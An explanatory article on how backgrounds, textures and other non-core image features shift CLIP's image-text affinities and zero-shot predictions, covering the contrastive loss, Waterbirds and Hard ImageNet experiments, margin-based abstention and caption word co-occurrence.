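# How background, texture and other non-core features sway CLIP's image-text scores and zero-shot predictions

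## What is a CLIP image-text score, and which image features ought to drive it?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that scores how well a text fits an image. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first CLIP models, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. CLIP can sort images into categories without any labelled examples of them, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each category, and the model picks the category whose text scores highest. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognition across 1,000 object categories, the best of the original models classified 76.2% of images correctly, matching ResNet-50, an earlier network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs.

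Other groups have since trained their own models by the same method, so "CLIP" now refers to both the technique and OpenAI's models. Image encoders of this type also supply the visual input for language models that accept pictures. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares 70 encoders for this use and notes that the encoder determines what visual information reaches the language model.

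The score is a single number, with no indication of which part of the image produced it. A high score for "duck" may come partly from the duck and partly from the pond.

### Two encoders and one number

A CLIP model has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder is either a ResNet, which applies layers of small filters to the picture, or a Vision Transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and processes them as a sequence. The text encoder is a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Each network outputs a vector called an embedding. Image and text embeddings have the same number of entries, and CLIP rescales both to length 1, so it can compare them directly.

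The comparison is an inner product. For an image $x$ with embedding $f(x)$ and a text $t$ with embedding $g(t)$,

$$A(x,t) = \langle f(x),\, g(t)\rangle .$$

*Dual Risk Minimization* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) calls this quantity the affinity of image and text. Both vectors have length 1, so the affinity equals the cosine of the angle between them and lies between −1 and 1.

Training sets the affinities. Radford and colleagues gathered their pairs by searching for texts that contained any of 500,000 query terms, with at most 20,000 pairs per term. At each training step the model receives a batch of $N$ pairs, 32,768 in their case, and computes the affinity of every image with every text. Only $N$ of those $N^2$ combinations are real pairs. The contrastive loss pushes their affinities up and the other $N^2-N$ down. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write it as the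 average of two terms. The first asks which text belongs to each image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(A(x_i,t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(A(x_i,t_j)/\tau)}$$

The second term swaps the roles of image and text, so its denominator sums over images $x_j$ for a fixed text $t_i$. Each fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct match, and the loss shrinks as that probability approaches 1.

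The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply a difference in affinity becomes a difference in probability, and the model learns it along with its other parameters. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and kept it from falling below 0.01 because training became unstable otherwise, and it ended at that limit.

### From scores to a prediction

Zero-shot classification reuses the training task. The user turns each class name into a prompt, by default something like "a photo of a cougar", and the text encoder embeds it. A new image $x$ then gets a probability for each class $y$:

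$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp(A(x,t_y)/\tau)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(A(x,t_{y'})/\tau)}$$

This function is a softmax, which makes all the values positive and scales them to sum to 1. The prediction is always the class with the largest affinity, so the temperature affects only how confident the probabilities look.

As an example, suppose CLIP compares a photograph of a landbird with two prompts, one for "landbird" and one for "waterbird", using $\tau = 0.01$. The affinities here are invented, but the calculation is the one CLIP uses.

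| Case | Affinity, "landbird" | Affinity, "waterbird" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.28 | 0.26 | 88% landbird |
| Water background adds 0.03 to "waterbird" alone | 0.28 | 0.29 | 73% waterbird |
| Water background adds 0.03 to both | 0.31 | 0.29 | 88% landbird |
| Clearer bird, with 0.03 added to "waterbird" alone | 0.32 | 0.29 | 95% landbird |

In the first row, the difference of 0.02 divided by 0.01 is 2, so the odds for landbird are $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1. In the second row, a change that looks negligible on a scale from −1 to 1 reverses the prediction. In the third row, the background moves both scores by more than the original gap between them, but the prediction stays the same because the same factor, $e^{3}$, multiplies every term of the softmax and cancels. Predictions depend only on the differences between class scores, so a background can greatly raise an image's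 affinity with a prompt without changing the prediction, provided that it raises the affinity with rival prompts equally. A change in one affinity is therefore not enough to show a change in accuracy.

In the last row, the background contributes the same 0.03 as before, but the bird itself gives "landbird" a lead of 0.06, so the prediction is still "landbird". The background changes the prediction only when its effect is larger than the image's margin, the difference between the two highest class scores.

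Real affinities fall in this range. *Modest-Align* (2025) reports an average of 30.48 for images and their own captions in COCO, a widely used collection of captioned photographs. That figure is the affinity divided by a temperature of 0.01, so the average affinity for text that fits is about 0.30. Good matches seem to fall so far short of 1 because of the geometry of the embeddings. Liang and colleagues found that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy two separate regions of the shared space. In their COCO sample, the average similarity between two image embeddings was 0.47, so by this measure two arbitrary photographs are typically more alike than a photograph and its caption. An affinity of 0.28 is therefore hard to interpret without the affinity of another class for comparison.

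### What defines a class and what merely accompanies it

Li and colleagues give a simple model of where images and labels come from:

$$X \leftarrow h_X(X_c, X_n, \varepsilon), \qquad Y \leftarrow h_Y(X_c)$$

Here $X$ is the image and $Y$ is its correct label. $X_c$ stands for the core features that define the class, such as a bird's bill and plumage. $X_n$ stands for the non-core features, such as background, lighting or drawing style, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The image depends on all three, but the label depends only on the core features, so a mallard pictured in a forest is still labeled a mallard.

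Core and non-core features may still be correlated, either because one influences the other or because a hidden factor influences both. For example, a duck's way of life explains both its webbed feet and the pond around it. Which features are core also depends on the task. Water is background for "mallard" but a core feature for "seashore".

To explain errors on new data, Li and colleagues assume that the functions $h_X$ and $h_Y$ and the noise behave the same way everywhere, while particular core and non-core features can appear together more or less often. A spurious correlation is a link between a non-core feature and a class that can weaken or reverse when these frequencies change. For example, a classifier that relies on water to recognise ducks will do well on photographs from a lake but fail on photographs from a farmyard. Distribution shift is the broader term for any difference between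 the data a model learned from and the data it is used on.

A good score need not ignore non-core features altogether. In the model the core features always determine the label, but the image may not show them clearly. The bird may be only forty pixels wide, or half hidden behind a reed. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier that detects whether a picture contains skis. Using the setting makes the classifier worse when the skis are easy to see and the setting is misleading, but better when the skis are hard to make out and the setting is typical.

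People use surroundings in the same way, especially when the object is hard to recognize alone. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, showed volunteers photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to name a marked object. The volunteers saw either the whole scene or only the box around the object. For the smallest objects, 16 to 32 pixels across, accuracy with the box alone was 14%, and the full scene raised it 4.7-fold. For the largest objects, accuracy with the box alone was 67%, and the full scene raised it only 1.1-fold.

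So core features should drive the score whenever they are visible. When they are not, the surroundings should contribute, but only to the extent that the surroundings correlate with the class in the data at hand. This last condition is difficult to meet because the model has no data on how often landbirds, for example, will appear near water in future photographs.

### Waterbirds and the worst group

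The standard test for this kind of failure is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, which comes with an outline of every bird, and pasting them onto scenes from the Places dataset. Seabirds and waterfowl, from albatrosses to mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests.

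The images fall into four groups, since each shows a waterbird or a landbird on a water or land background. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The validation and test sets contain 1,199 and 5,794 images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). Both sets split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, which removes the correlation between bird and background found in training.

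In the Waterbirds training set, the 95-to-5 split makes water 19 times as common behind a waterbird as behind a landbird, so seeing water should multiply the odds of "waterbird" by 19. At temperature 0.01, an extra 0.03 of affinity multiplies those odds by $e^3$, or about 20. The shift that made the prediction wrong in the second row of the table is therefore almost exactly right for a water background in the training set, but in the test set a water background should not change the odds.

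Average accuracy can conceal such a dependence. A classifier that looked only at the background and never at the bird would score 95% on data with the training proportions, while getting every landbird on water and every waterbird on land wrong. Sagawa and colleagues therefore report worst-group accuracy:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \text{accuracy on group } g$$

The background-only classifier scores 0% by this measure. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy on test images was 97.3%, with groups weighted by their share of the training data, and its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, the average was 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst group was 6.7%.

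The same test means something slightly different for zero-shot CLIP, which was not trained on the Waterbirds training set, so that set's skewed proportions cannot explain its errors. If CLIP does badly on landbirds over water, it may have learned to associate water with waterbirds during pretraining, though the birds in that group may also be hard to tell apart. The images are also unrealistic composites, such as a forest bird pasted onto an ocean, and CLIP may respond to that oddity. Some of the original labels are wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on a corrected version of the dataset.

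### Why zero-shot CLIP first looked robust

In 2021 there was good reason to think that CLIP largely avoided the problem of relying on non-core features. Radford and colleagues tested it on seven image collections that share classes with ImageNet but differ in other ways. These included sketches, artistic renditions, video frames and ObjectNet, which shows household objects with deliberately varied backgrounds and viewpoints. Networks trained on ImageNet lose a great deal of accuracy on these collections. ResNet-101, for example, makes five times as many mistakes on them as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these collections by up to 75%.

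The explanation that Radford and colleagues offered was intuitive. A model cannot exploit quirks peculiar to ImageNet if it has never trained on ImageNet.

Later work confirmed the high accuracy but explained it differently. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) measured effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict. They recovered the original captions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained models on the same images with either captions or class labels. Training with captions did not increase effective robustness. Almost all of CLIP's gain came from the variety of its training images, and little or none came from the contrastive loss.

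Earlier comparisons measured ordinary accuracy only on ImageNet, which some of the models had been trained on and the CLIP-style models had not. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) also took into account accuracy on held-out images from the CLIP-style models' own training data. For models trained on LAION, a public collection of web images and captions, this reduced average effective robustness from about 6 percentage points to zero. The method requires access to the training data, so it cannot show whether the same is true of OpenAI's own models, whose data are private.

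CLIP's accuracy on sketches and art seems to depend partly on whether its training data included those styles at all. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimated that at least 7.9% of the images in a de-duplicated LAION set, or about 16 million, are drawings, paintings and other renditions. CLIP models that they trained only on natural photographs did markedly worse on sketches and art. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) found that removing the training images most similar to the test sets reduced accuracy only slightly, so near-copies of the test images don't explain CLIP's performance.

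CLIP's data may explain its weaknesses as well as its strengths. Radford and colleagues cautioned in a footnote that a zero-shot model can still exploit spurious correlations shared by its pretraining data and the test data. For example, most photographs of ducks show water, both in web crawls and in benchmarks, so a model that relies on the water will do well on both. Detecting this reliance requires test images that break the usual pairing, and results on such benchmarks have since cast doubt on the 2021 claim.

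## How much of the score comes from the background?

The simplest way to measure the background's contribution is to erase it and recompute the affinity. Li and colleagues did this with 19,097 photographs from Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes with an outline of every object. They scored each photograph whole, without its background, and without the object.

They also compared two kinds of prompt. A default prompt, such as "An image of balance beam", names only the class. A concept description, such as "A long, thin piece of wood or metal elevated off the ground", lists the visible core features of the class and leaves out its surroundings. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write these descriptions because they wanted a fine-tuning signal that depended on the object.

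| Mean affinity with the correct class | Whole image | Background removed | Object removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 0.3473 | 0.2393 (−31.1%) | 0.3407 (−1.9%) |
| Concept description | 0.2660 | 0.2387 (−10.3%) | 0.1180 (−55.6%) |

With default prompts, cutting the object out of a photograph barely lowers its average affinity with the class name. The remaining background also scores much higher on average than the object on its own.

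In two examples, removing the object raised the image's affinity with the default prompt. A photograph of a balance beam scored 0.367, which fell to 0.262 without the background but rose to 0.395 without the beam. Removing the bar from a photograph of a gymnastic horizontal bar raised the affinity from 0.333 to 0.367. With the concept description of the balance beam, the affinity fell much more without the beam than without the background, as one would hope. It was 0.286 for the whole image, 0.281 without the background and 0.123 without the beam.

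In the first row of the table, the object alone keeps an affinity of 0.24 and the background alone keeps 0.34, which together far exceed the whole image's 0.35. The row therefore doesn't show that 31% of the score comes from the background. Percentages also measure from zero, but Li and colleagues found that an image seldom has a very small affinity even with the description of a class it does not show. Dividing the score into shares would require a baseline, such as the affinity of an image with neither the object nor its usual background.

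The absolute changes are more informative. Removing the background lowers the default-prompt affinity by 0.108, and removing the object lowers it by 0.007. At a temperature of 0.01, a drop of 0.108 in one class's score would divide that class's odds by about 49,000 if the other classes' scores stayed the same. Default prompts give affinities 0.08 higher than the other kind of prompt on whole photographs, but the two kinds give nearly identical affinities once the background is removed (0.2393 and 0.2387).

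### Unusual classes and unnatural images

*Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) is close to a worst case by design. It builds on earlier work in which annotators inspected the five internal features that contributed most to each class in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The annotators judged most of these features to be core for most classes, but judged all five to be spurious for 15 classes. Those 15 classes make up the dataset and include skis, snorkels, seat belts, hockey pucks and the space bar of a keyboard.

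The objects in these photographs tend to be small and off-centre, and standard resizing and cropping sometimes remove them. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), a study of misleading features across ImageNet, notes the same problem with test images of balance beams and pucks, where cropping can leave only the gym or the ice rink as evidence of the class.

Like CLIP, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels relies on the background in these classes. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi removed the object from Hard ImageNet images and had the model choose among all 1,000 classes. It still picked the original class for more than half of the images, several times the rate for more typical classes.

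Ordinary classes look better. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, examined ten everyday categories, among them cars, dogs and ships. In their main test they left every region in place and added random noise to either the object or the background. If $a_{fg}$ is the accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background and $\bar a$ the mean of the two, their measure of relative foreground sensitivity is

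$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)} .$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that mean accuracy, so the measure runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. The models were more sensitive to the object on average, although contrastive training, the method behind CLIP, lowered the measure. For ships and cats, noise on the background often did more harm. These tests used CLIP's image encoder with a trained classification layer in place of text prompts, so they measure what a classifier can get from the image embeddings, without any effect of the prompts. On Hard ImageNet, the same measure was often negative for the two ImageNet-trained networks in that study. The 1.9% drop for a missing object is therefore unlikely to hold for a typical class.

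A second objection is that cut-outs are unnatural. CLIP was trained on few photographs of a snorkel in an empty frame, so the affinity may fall partly because the picture is unusual. Erasing the object may instead keep the affinity too high, because a blank patch in the shape of a ski still shows the ski's outline. Li and colleagues do not specify how they filled the erased regions.

Moayeri, Singla and Feizi measured how much an object's outline matters to a ResNet-50 whose last layer they had retrained on the 15 classes. Its accuracy was 94.3% on intact images, 75.9% when grey covered only the object, and 69.4% when grey covered the whole rectangle around the object, which also hid its outline. Seeing the outline added only 6.5 points, so most of the remaining accuracy came from elsewhere in the image.

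Li and colleagues also scored the concept descriptions on the same altered images. Removing the background lowered the default prompts' scores four times as much as the descriptions' scores, whereas oddity alone should have lowered both about equally. The descriptions lost more than half their affinity when the object was removed, so an outline was not enough to keep their scores high. Unnaturalness may account for some of the 0.108, but probably not most of it.

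*Spurious Features Everywhere* avoids the problem by using real photographs. Human labellers checked 75 photographs for each of 100 ImageNet classes, all showing a feature that often accompanies the class but not the class itself, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. A classifier should give these photographs a lower probability for the class than it gives test images that do show the class. An ImageNet classifier built on a CLIP ViT-L/14 ranked the two kinds of image correctly in about 91% of comparisons, against 80% for a large network trained on ImageNet alone. The test is demanding because each photograph had already been misclassified by at least two of four other classifiers.

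Dai and Joshi (2024), in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, ran a similar test with plain CLIP affinities. They gathered 800 to 1,000 photographs of each of several landscapes and animals. The prompt "a photo of a camel" had a high affinity with photographs of deserts without camels, as did "a photo of a cow" with photographs of pastures without cows. But they found no comparable difference between forest and desert for "a photo of a dog", as one would expect of an animal that people photograph everywhere.

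### From affinity to prediction

These tests show that backgrounds raise the affinity with a class name. But Li and colleagues report only the affinity with the correct class, so we can't tell whether any prediction changed. An average affinity also doesn't identify which image regions contributed to a particular mistake, which would require other methods.

The structure of the embeddings helps explain when a background will matter. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) made 300,000 composite images by pasting objects from COCO onto scenes from Places. They embedded the object, the background and the composite separately, then compared the composite's embedding with the sum of the other two. The cosine similarity averaged 0.82 for a CLIP ViT-B/16 and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a later model of the same family. Networks of that size trained on ImageNet labels scored 0.72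 to 0.75.

Some of this agreement is automatic, because CLIP's image embeddings all lie fairly close together. If any two had a similarity of 0.47, as Liang and colleagues measured on COCO, an unrelated photograph would score about 0.55. But 0.82 is well above that, so treating the embedding as a sum is a reasonable rough approximation.

Write $o$ for the object alone and $b$ for the background alone. If the embedding of the full image $x$ is the rescaled sum of their embeddings, the difference between two class scores also splits into two parts:

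$$A(x,t_1)-A(x,t_2)\approx\frac{[A(o,t_1)-A(o,t_2)]+[A(b,t_1)-A(b,t_2)]}{\lVert f(o)+f(b)\rVert}$$

The background affects the prediction only through the second bracket, its own preference between the two prompts.

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, separated this preference from any lift that the background gives to both scores alike. They took the highest class score $\ell_{(1)}$ and the second highest $\ell_{(2)}$ and computed their average and their difference:

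$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ell_{(1)}+\ell_{(2)}\right), \qquad \delta = \ell_{(1)}-\ell_{(2)}$$

For CLIP, each score $\ell$ is the affinity multiplied by 100. The average $\mu$ measures how well the picture fits the prompts in general, and the difference $\delta$ is the margin. In the earlier example of a landbird with affinities of 0.28 and 0.26, the average is 27 and the margin is 2. A background that adds 0.03 to both affinities raises the average to 30 and leaves the margin at 2.

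Sahoo and colleagues then made four new composite images of each of the 5,794 birds in the Waterbirds test set, 23,176 in all. The bird, its position and its size were the same in all four. This let them compare the effect of switching the background between land and water with the effect of switching to another scene of the same type. The same-type switch is an important control because any new scene will change the scores a little.

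The models tested were OpenAI's CLIP, a CLIP model trained on LAION, and SigLIP, which learns from a separate yes-or-no judgement on each image-text pair. The prompts named bird species. Switching the background between land and water moved the margin more than switching to another background of the same type: 1.67 times as much for OpenAI CLIP, 1.56 times for LAION CLIP and 1.39 times for SigLIP. The average moved only 1.04 to 1.09 times as much, across these prompts and a second set described below. Whether a scene is land or water therefore mainly affects the margin, which decides the prediction.

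Changing the background also changed the predictions. Accuracy improved when birds that had started on the wrong background for their class were given a suitable one, and fell when birds were moved off their usual background. Both effects appeared in all 12 combinations of model, prompt set and bird group.

A ratio of 1.67 means that swapping one pond for another moves the margin 60% as much as swapping the pond for a forest, so the particular scene matters a good deal apart from its type. SigLIP did not meet Sahoo and colleagues' criterion of a ratio reliably above 1.5. When they rescaled each component by how much it normally varies between images, SigLIP's average moved slightly more than its margin. The evidence that background type works through the margin is therefore good for the two CLIP models but weaker for SigLIP. The images are also composites, so pasting may have introduced artefacts.

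### Abstaining when unsure

The distinction matters for a classifier that answers only when its confidence score for an image is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains, perhaps passing the image to a person. The margin is a natural choice of score because a small margin suggests an uncertain prediction. But if the background affects the margin, the classifier will abstain more often on birds in unfamiliar places.

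Sahoo and colleagues compared the margin with the maximum score $\ell_{(1)}$, which equals $\mu + \delta/2$. The maximum score thus mixes in the average, the component that hardly depends on background type. They set each threshold so that the classifier would answer about 80% of a separate set of images, then applied it to the test set. Coverage is the fraction of images the classifier answers. With $C$ for overall coverage and $C_g$ for coverage within group $g$, the coverage gap is

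$$\Delta = C - \min_g C_g .$$

The other dataset, NICO++, contains real photographs of 60 categories in six contexts, which serve as the groups: autumn, dim light, grass, outdoor, rock and water. In each cell of the table below, the left number is for the margin and the right number is for the maximum score. Error rates count only the images for which the classifier gave a prediction.

| Dataset and model | Coverage gap (points) | Overall error (%) | Worst-group error (%) |
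|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, OpenAI CLIP | 13.3 / 4.2 | 9.8 / 12.2 | 28.1 / 26.1 |
| Waterbirds, LAION CLIP | 22.0 / 4.0 | 7.3 / 9.2 | 25.7 / 25.4 |
| Waterbirds, SigLIP | 15.6 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 3.0 | 5.3 / 7.1 |
| NICO++, OpenAI CLIP | 6.1 / 6.4 | 6.6 / 10.9 | 11.3 / 16.7 |
| NICO++, LAION CLIP | 7.3 / 4.7 | 5.2 / 9.3 | 8.8 / 15.4 |
| NICO++, SigLIP | 9.6 / 5.3 | 1.9 / 5.8 | 2.6 / 9.1 |

On Waterbirds, a classifier using LAION CLIP's margin answered 82% of images overall but only 60% of those in its least-answered group. When it used the maximum score instead, it answered about 76% of the least-answered group.

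The gap arises because the margin is more closely tied to the background than the maximum score is. A randomly chosen bird on its usual background had a larger margin than a randomly chosen bird on the other background 69% to 75% of the time, depending on the model. For the maximum score, the figure was 58% to 61%, where 50% would mean no connection to the background. The margin showed the same pattern among images the model classified correctly, so the classifier abstains on many birds it would have identified, because they are not on their usual background.

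The maximum score is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which is a reason not to use it everywhere. With it, overall error on Waterbirds rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points, while the changes in worst-group error were too small to distinguish from chance.

Adding random numbers to the confidence score is another simple way to make coverage more even. The noise affects all groups alike but contains no information about whether a prediction is correct. Sahoo and colleagues used this as a baseline, blending the margin with increasing amounts of noise. On Waterbirds with species prompts, the maximum score beat the baseline, with error 2.1 to 3.3 points lower at the same coverage gap. On NICO++ it mostly did not. For OpenAI CLIP, a noisy margin did at least as well on both coverage and error, and for the other two models the maximum score was within 0.4 points of the baseline.

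NICO++ probably differs because its contexts do not single out a class. Waterbirds has only two classes, and the background favours one of them. Grass in NICO++ is a plausible setting for many animals, so it may raise the top two scores together without changing the margin. Sahoo and colleagues found weak support for this on NICO++, where the average carried slightly more information about context than the margin did, though the difference was clear only for LAION CLIP.

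Using a larger model does not reliably narrow the margin's coverage gap. Moving from OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to its ViT-L/14 raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.5% to 95.0% but widened the gap from 13.3 to 31.8 points. The same change in size narrowed the gap from 22.0 to 9.1 points in the LAION models.

### The water in "waterbird"

All the Waterbirds figures so far from Sahoo and colleagues use the names of the 200 species in the dataset, as in "a photo of a Black footed Albatross." The classifier scores every species and pools the scores into two classes:

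$$\ell_c(x) = \log \sum_{s \in c} \exp \ell_s(x)$$

This is equivalent to adding up the softmax probabilities of all the species in a class. Sahoo and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach of using just two prompts, "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird", but it worked much less well.

| Model | Accuracy with 200 species names | Accuracy with "waterbird" and "landbird" |
|---|---|---|
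| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 84.5% | 70.6% |
| LAION CLIP ViT-B/32 | 86.7% | 61.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 93.8% | 81.4% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 95.0% | 83.9% |
| LAION CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93.4% | 74.2% |

Always answering "landbird" would be correct for 77.8% of the test set, and three of the five models did worse than that with the two class names.

Letting the model abstain on low-confidence images did not help the worst group either. With the two class names as prompts and the margin as the confidence score, LAION CLIP ViT-B/32 was wrong on 73.0% of the images it answered in its worst group when the threshold was set to answer 90% of all images. With a 70% target, it was wrong on 78.6%, because the stricter threshold removed a larger share of that group's right answers than of its wrong ones.

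One problem is that the class names "waterbird" and "landbird" contain the names of the backgrounds, water and land. A picture of a sparrow over a lake does show a bird and water, so a model that matches words to image content could reasonably score "waterbird" higher. Zaazou and Thomas found that the text encoders of such models treat a text much like the sum of its parts, which makes this explanation more plausible. Both concepts are also rare compared with what a model can learn from the web, as *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (2022) points out. CLIP may not have reliably learned that a waterbird is a kind of bird defined by its anatomy and habits, and may rely on the words within the name instead.

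Dai and Joshi erased the backgrounds from Waterbirds images and classified them with the two class names, "landbird" and "waterbird". With all three architectures they tried, accuracy rose for landbirds that had been on water and waterbirds that had been on land, and it fell for waterbirds that had been on water. The background was clearly swaying predictions, but the result has two possible explanations. CLIP may have learned that ducks and gulls live near water, which would be a spurious correlation in the usual sense. Or it may simply have been matching the "water" in the prompt to the water in the picture, which would not be.

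Using species names removes the background word from the prompts, but it also gives the classifier information about which birds belong to which class, so the difference in accuracy does not isolate the effect of the word. The paired swaps are more useful here. With species names, changing the background type still moved the margin 1.39 to 1.67 times as much as the same-type control did, compared with a highest ratio of 1.93 with the two class names. Backgrounds therefore sway CLIP on Waterbirds even when the prompts never mention them, but tests that use "waterbird" and "landbird" probably overstate how often the background leads CLIP to misclassify a bird.

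## Why does training tie backgrounds to class names?

CLIP's training data pair whole photographs with whole captions, and nothing marks which part of an image a word refers to. Fang and colleagues give the example of a Flickr photograph that ImageNet labels "drake", which has the title "Reflected Duck" and tags that include "lake", "water" and "bird". From this pair, a model can learn to associate the word "duck" with a lake as easily as with a bill and feathers.

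### What the loss rewards

If a batch contains a photograph of a duck on a pond with the caption "a duck", the model has to score that caption above the 32,767 others. Recognising the duck would usually be enough, but the water also helps, because it makes captions about desks or trains less likely. Any feature that improves the odds of the right caption lowers the loss, even if the caption doesn't mention it.

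The other half of the loss asks which image belongs to each text. Ignoring the rescaling to length 1, this half moves the embedding of a text $t_i$ in the direction

$$f(x_i)-\sum_j q_j\, f(x_j),$$

where $q_j$ is the probability the model currently gives to image $x_j$ as the match for $t_i$. The embedding of "a duck" therefore moves towards the photograph it came with and away from the rest of the batch. Over many batches, whatever is equally common in all photographs cancels out. Bills and feathers remain, and so does water, because it is more common in photographs of ducks than in photographs generally. A swan on a lake would push the other way, since it has the water without the duck, but such near-misses are probably rare in a random batch of web images. *SAGE* (2025) describes the same process for landbirds: if most photographs with the caption "a photo of a landbird" show land, that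 text may end up aligned with land instead of with the bird.

The endpoint of this process has an exact form. In Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, the starting point is a known result about which scores minimise CLIP's loss when the amount of data is unlimited:

$$\frac{A(x,t)}{\tau}=\ln\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}+\text{constant}$$

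The fraction compares how often image $x$ and text $t$ occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Its logarithm is their pointwise mutual information, or PMI. When two prompts compete for one image, $p(x)$ and the constant cancel. If the object $o$ and the background $b$ also vary independently among photographs with the same caption, the difference between the scores splits in two:

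$$\frac{A(x,t_1)-A(x,t_2)}{\tau}=\ln\frac{p(o\mid t_1)}{p(o\mid t_2)}+\ln\frac{p(b\mid t_1)}{p(b\mid t_2)}$$

Suppose 60% of photographs captioned "duck" show water, compared with 3% of those captioned "hen". The second term is then $\ln 20$, or about 3, which at a temperature of 0.01 gives "duck" an extra 0.03 of affinity. As with water in the Waterbirds training set, a shift of this size is correct as long as the training proportions hold.

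But this can't be the whole explanation. A hen's comb is so rare in photographs of ducks that the first term should easily outweigh the second when a hen is clearly visible on a pond. If a model still answers "duck", it is extracting too little evidence from the hen itself.

One likely reason is that scenery is easier to learn. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that lowering CLIP's loss on $N$ pairs raises a lower bound, $\ln N$ minus the loss, on the mutual information between image and text embeddings (the average PMI over all pairs). Information from the pond counts as much as information from the duck. Once an easy feature has brought the loss down, less remains to be gained from a harder one.

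*Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adding meaningless matching markers to images and their captions, then fine-tuning CLIP and training a smaller model from scratch on the altered data. Both models mainly learned the markers and neglected other information that the images and captions shared. Two methods meant to discourage such shortcuts helped only partly. A planted marker is a much stronger clue to the right caption than water is, so ordinary scenery should make a model neglect the object less.

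### Word pairs in the training captions

If CLIP learns which things go together, its accuracy on an object should depend on what else is in the picture. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested this with LAION-400M, which holds 400 million of LAION's image-caption pairs. They counted how often words appear in the same caption and computed the PMI of each pair of words:

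$$\text{PMI}(c_1,c_2)=\ln\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

This is the same quantity as before, but for two words in a caption instead of an image and a text. In an invented set of a million captions, 2,000 contain "duck", 5,000 contain "pond" and 8,000 contain "desk".

| Word pair | Captions with both | Expected by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| duck, pond | 500 | 10 | ln 50 = 3.9 |
| duck, desk | 4 | 16 | ln 0.25 = −1.4 |

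Dividing by the expected count matters because CLIP is known to do better on concepts that are common in its training data. A rare pair may simply consist of two rare words, and PMI corrects for that. (Qu and Xie divide their counts by the number of distinct words, not the number of captions. Apart from some smoothing for pairs that never occur, this only adds the same constant to every PMI.)

Qu and Xie assume that caption words reflect what the images show, and they acknowledge that they could not check this against human annotations. A photographer may not mention a pond that appears in the photograph, or may tag the photograph with a town that isn't visible in it.

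For the main test, Qu and Xie paired the names of ImageNet classes with other words that can be pictured, choosing 200,000 pairs across the full range of PMI. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and the image generator Flux.1-dev made an image from each caption. A CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M then classified each image by ImageNet class. Accuracy correlated with PMI ($r=0.97$) and was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of images with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. Averaging the PMI over all the word pairs in each caption, instead of only the chosen pair, raised the correlation to 0.99 and the gap to 18 points.

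The correlation of 0.97 must describe average accuracy over sets of images with similar PMI. Any single prediction is either right or wrong, so a gap of 14 points cannot produce such a high correlation across individual images. Average accuracy varies very regularly with PMI, but PMI would be a poor guide to whether CLIP will classify a particular image correctly.

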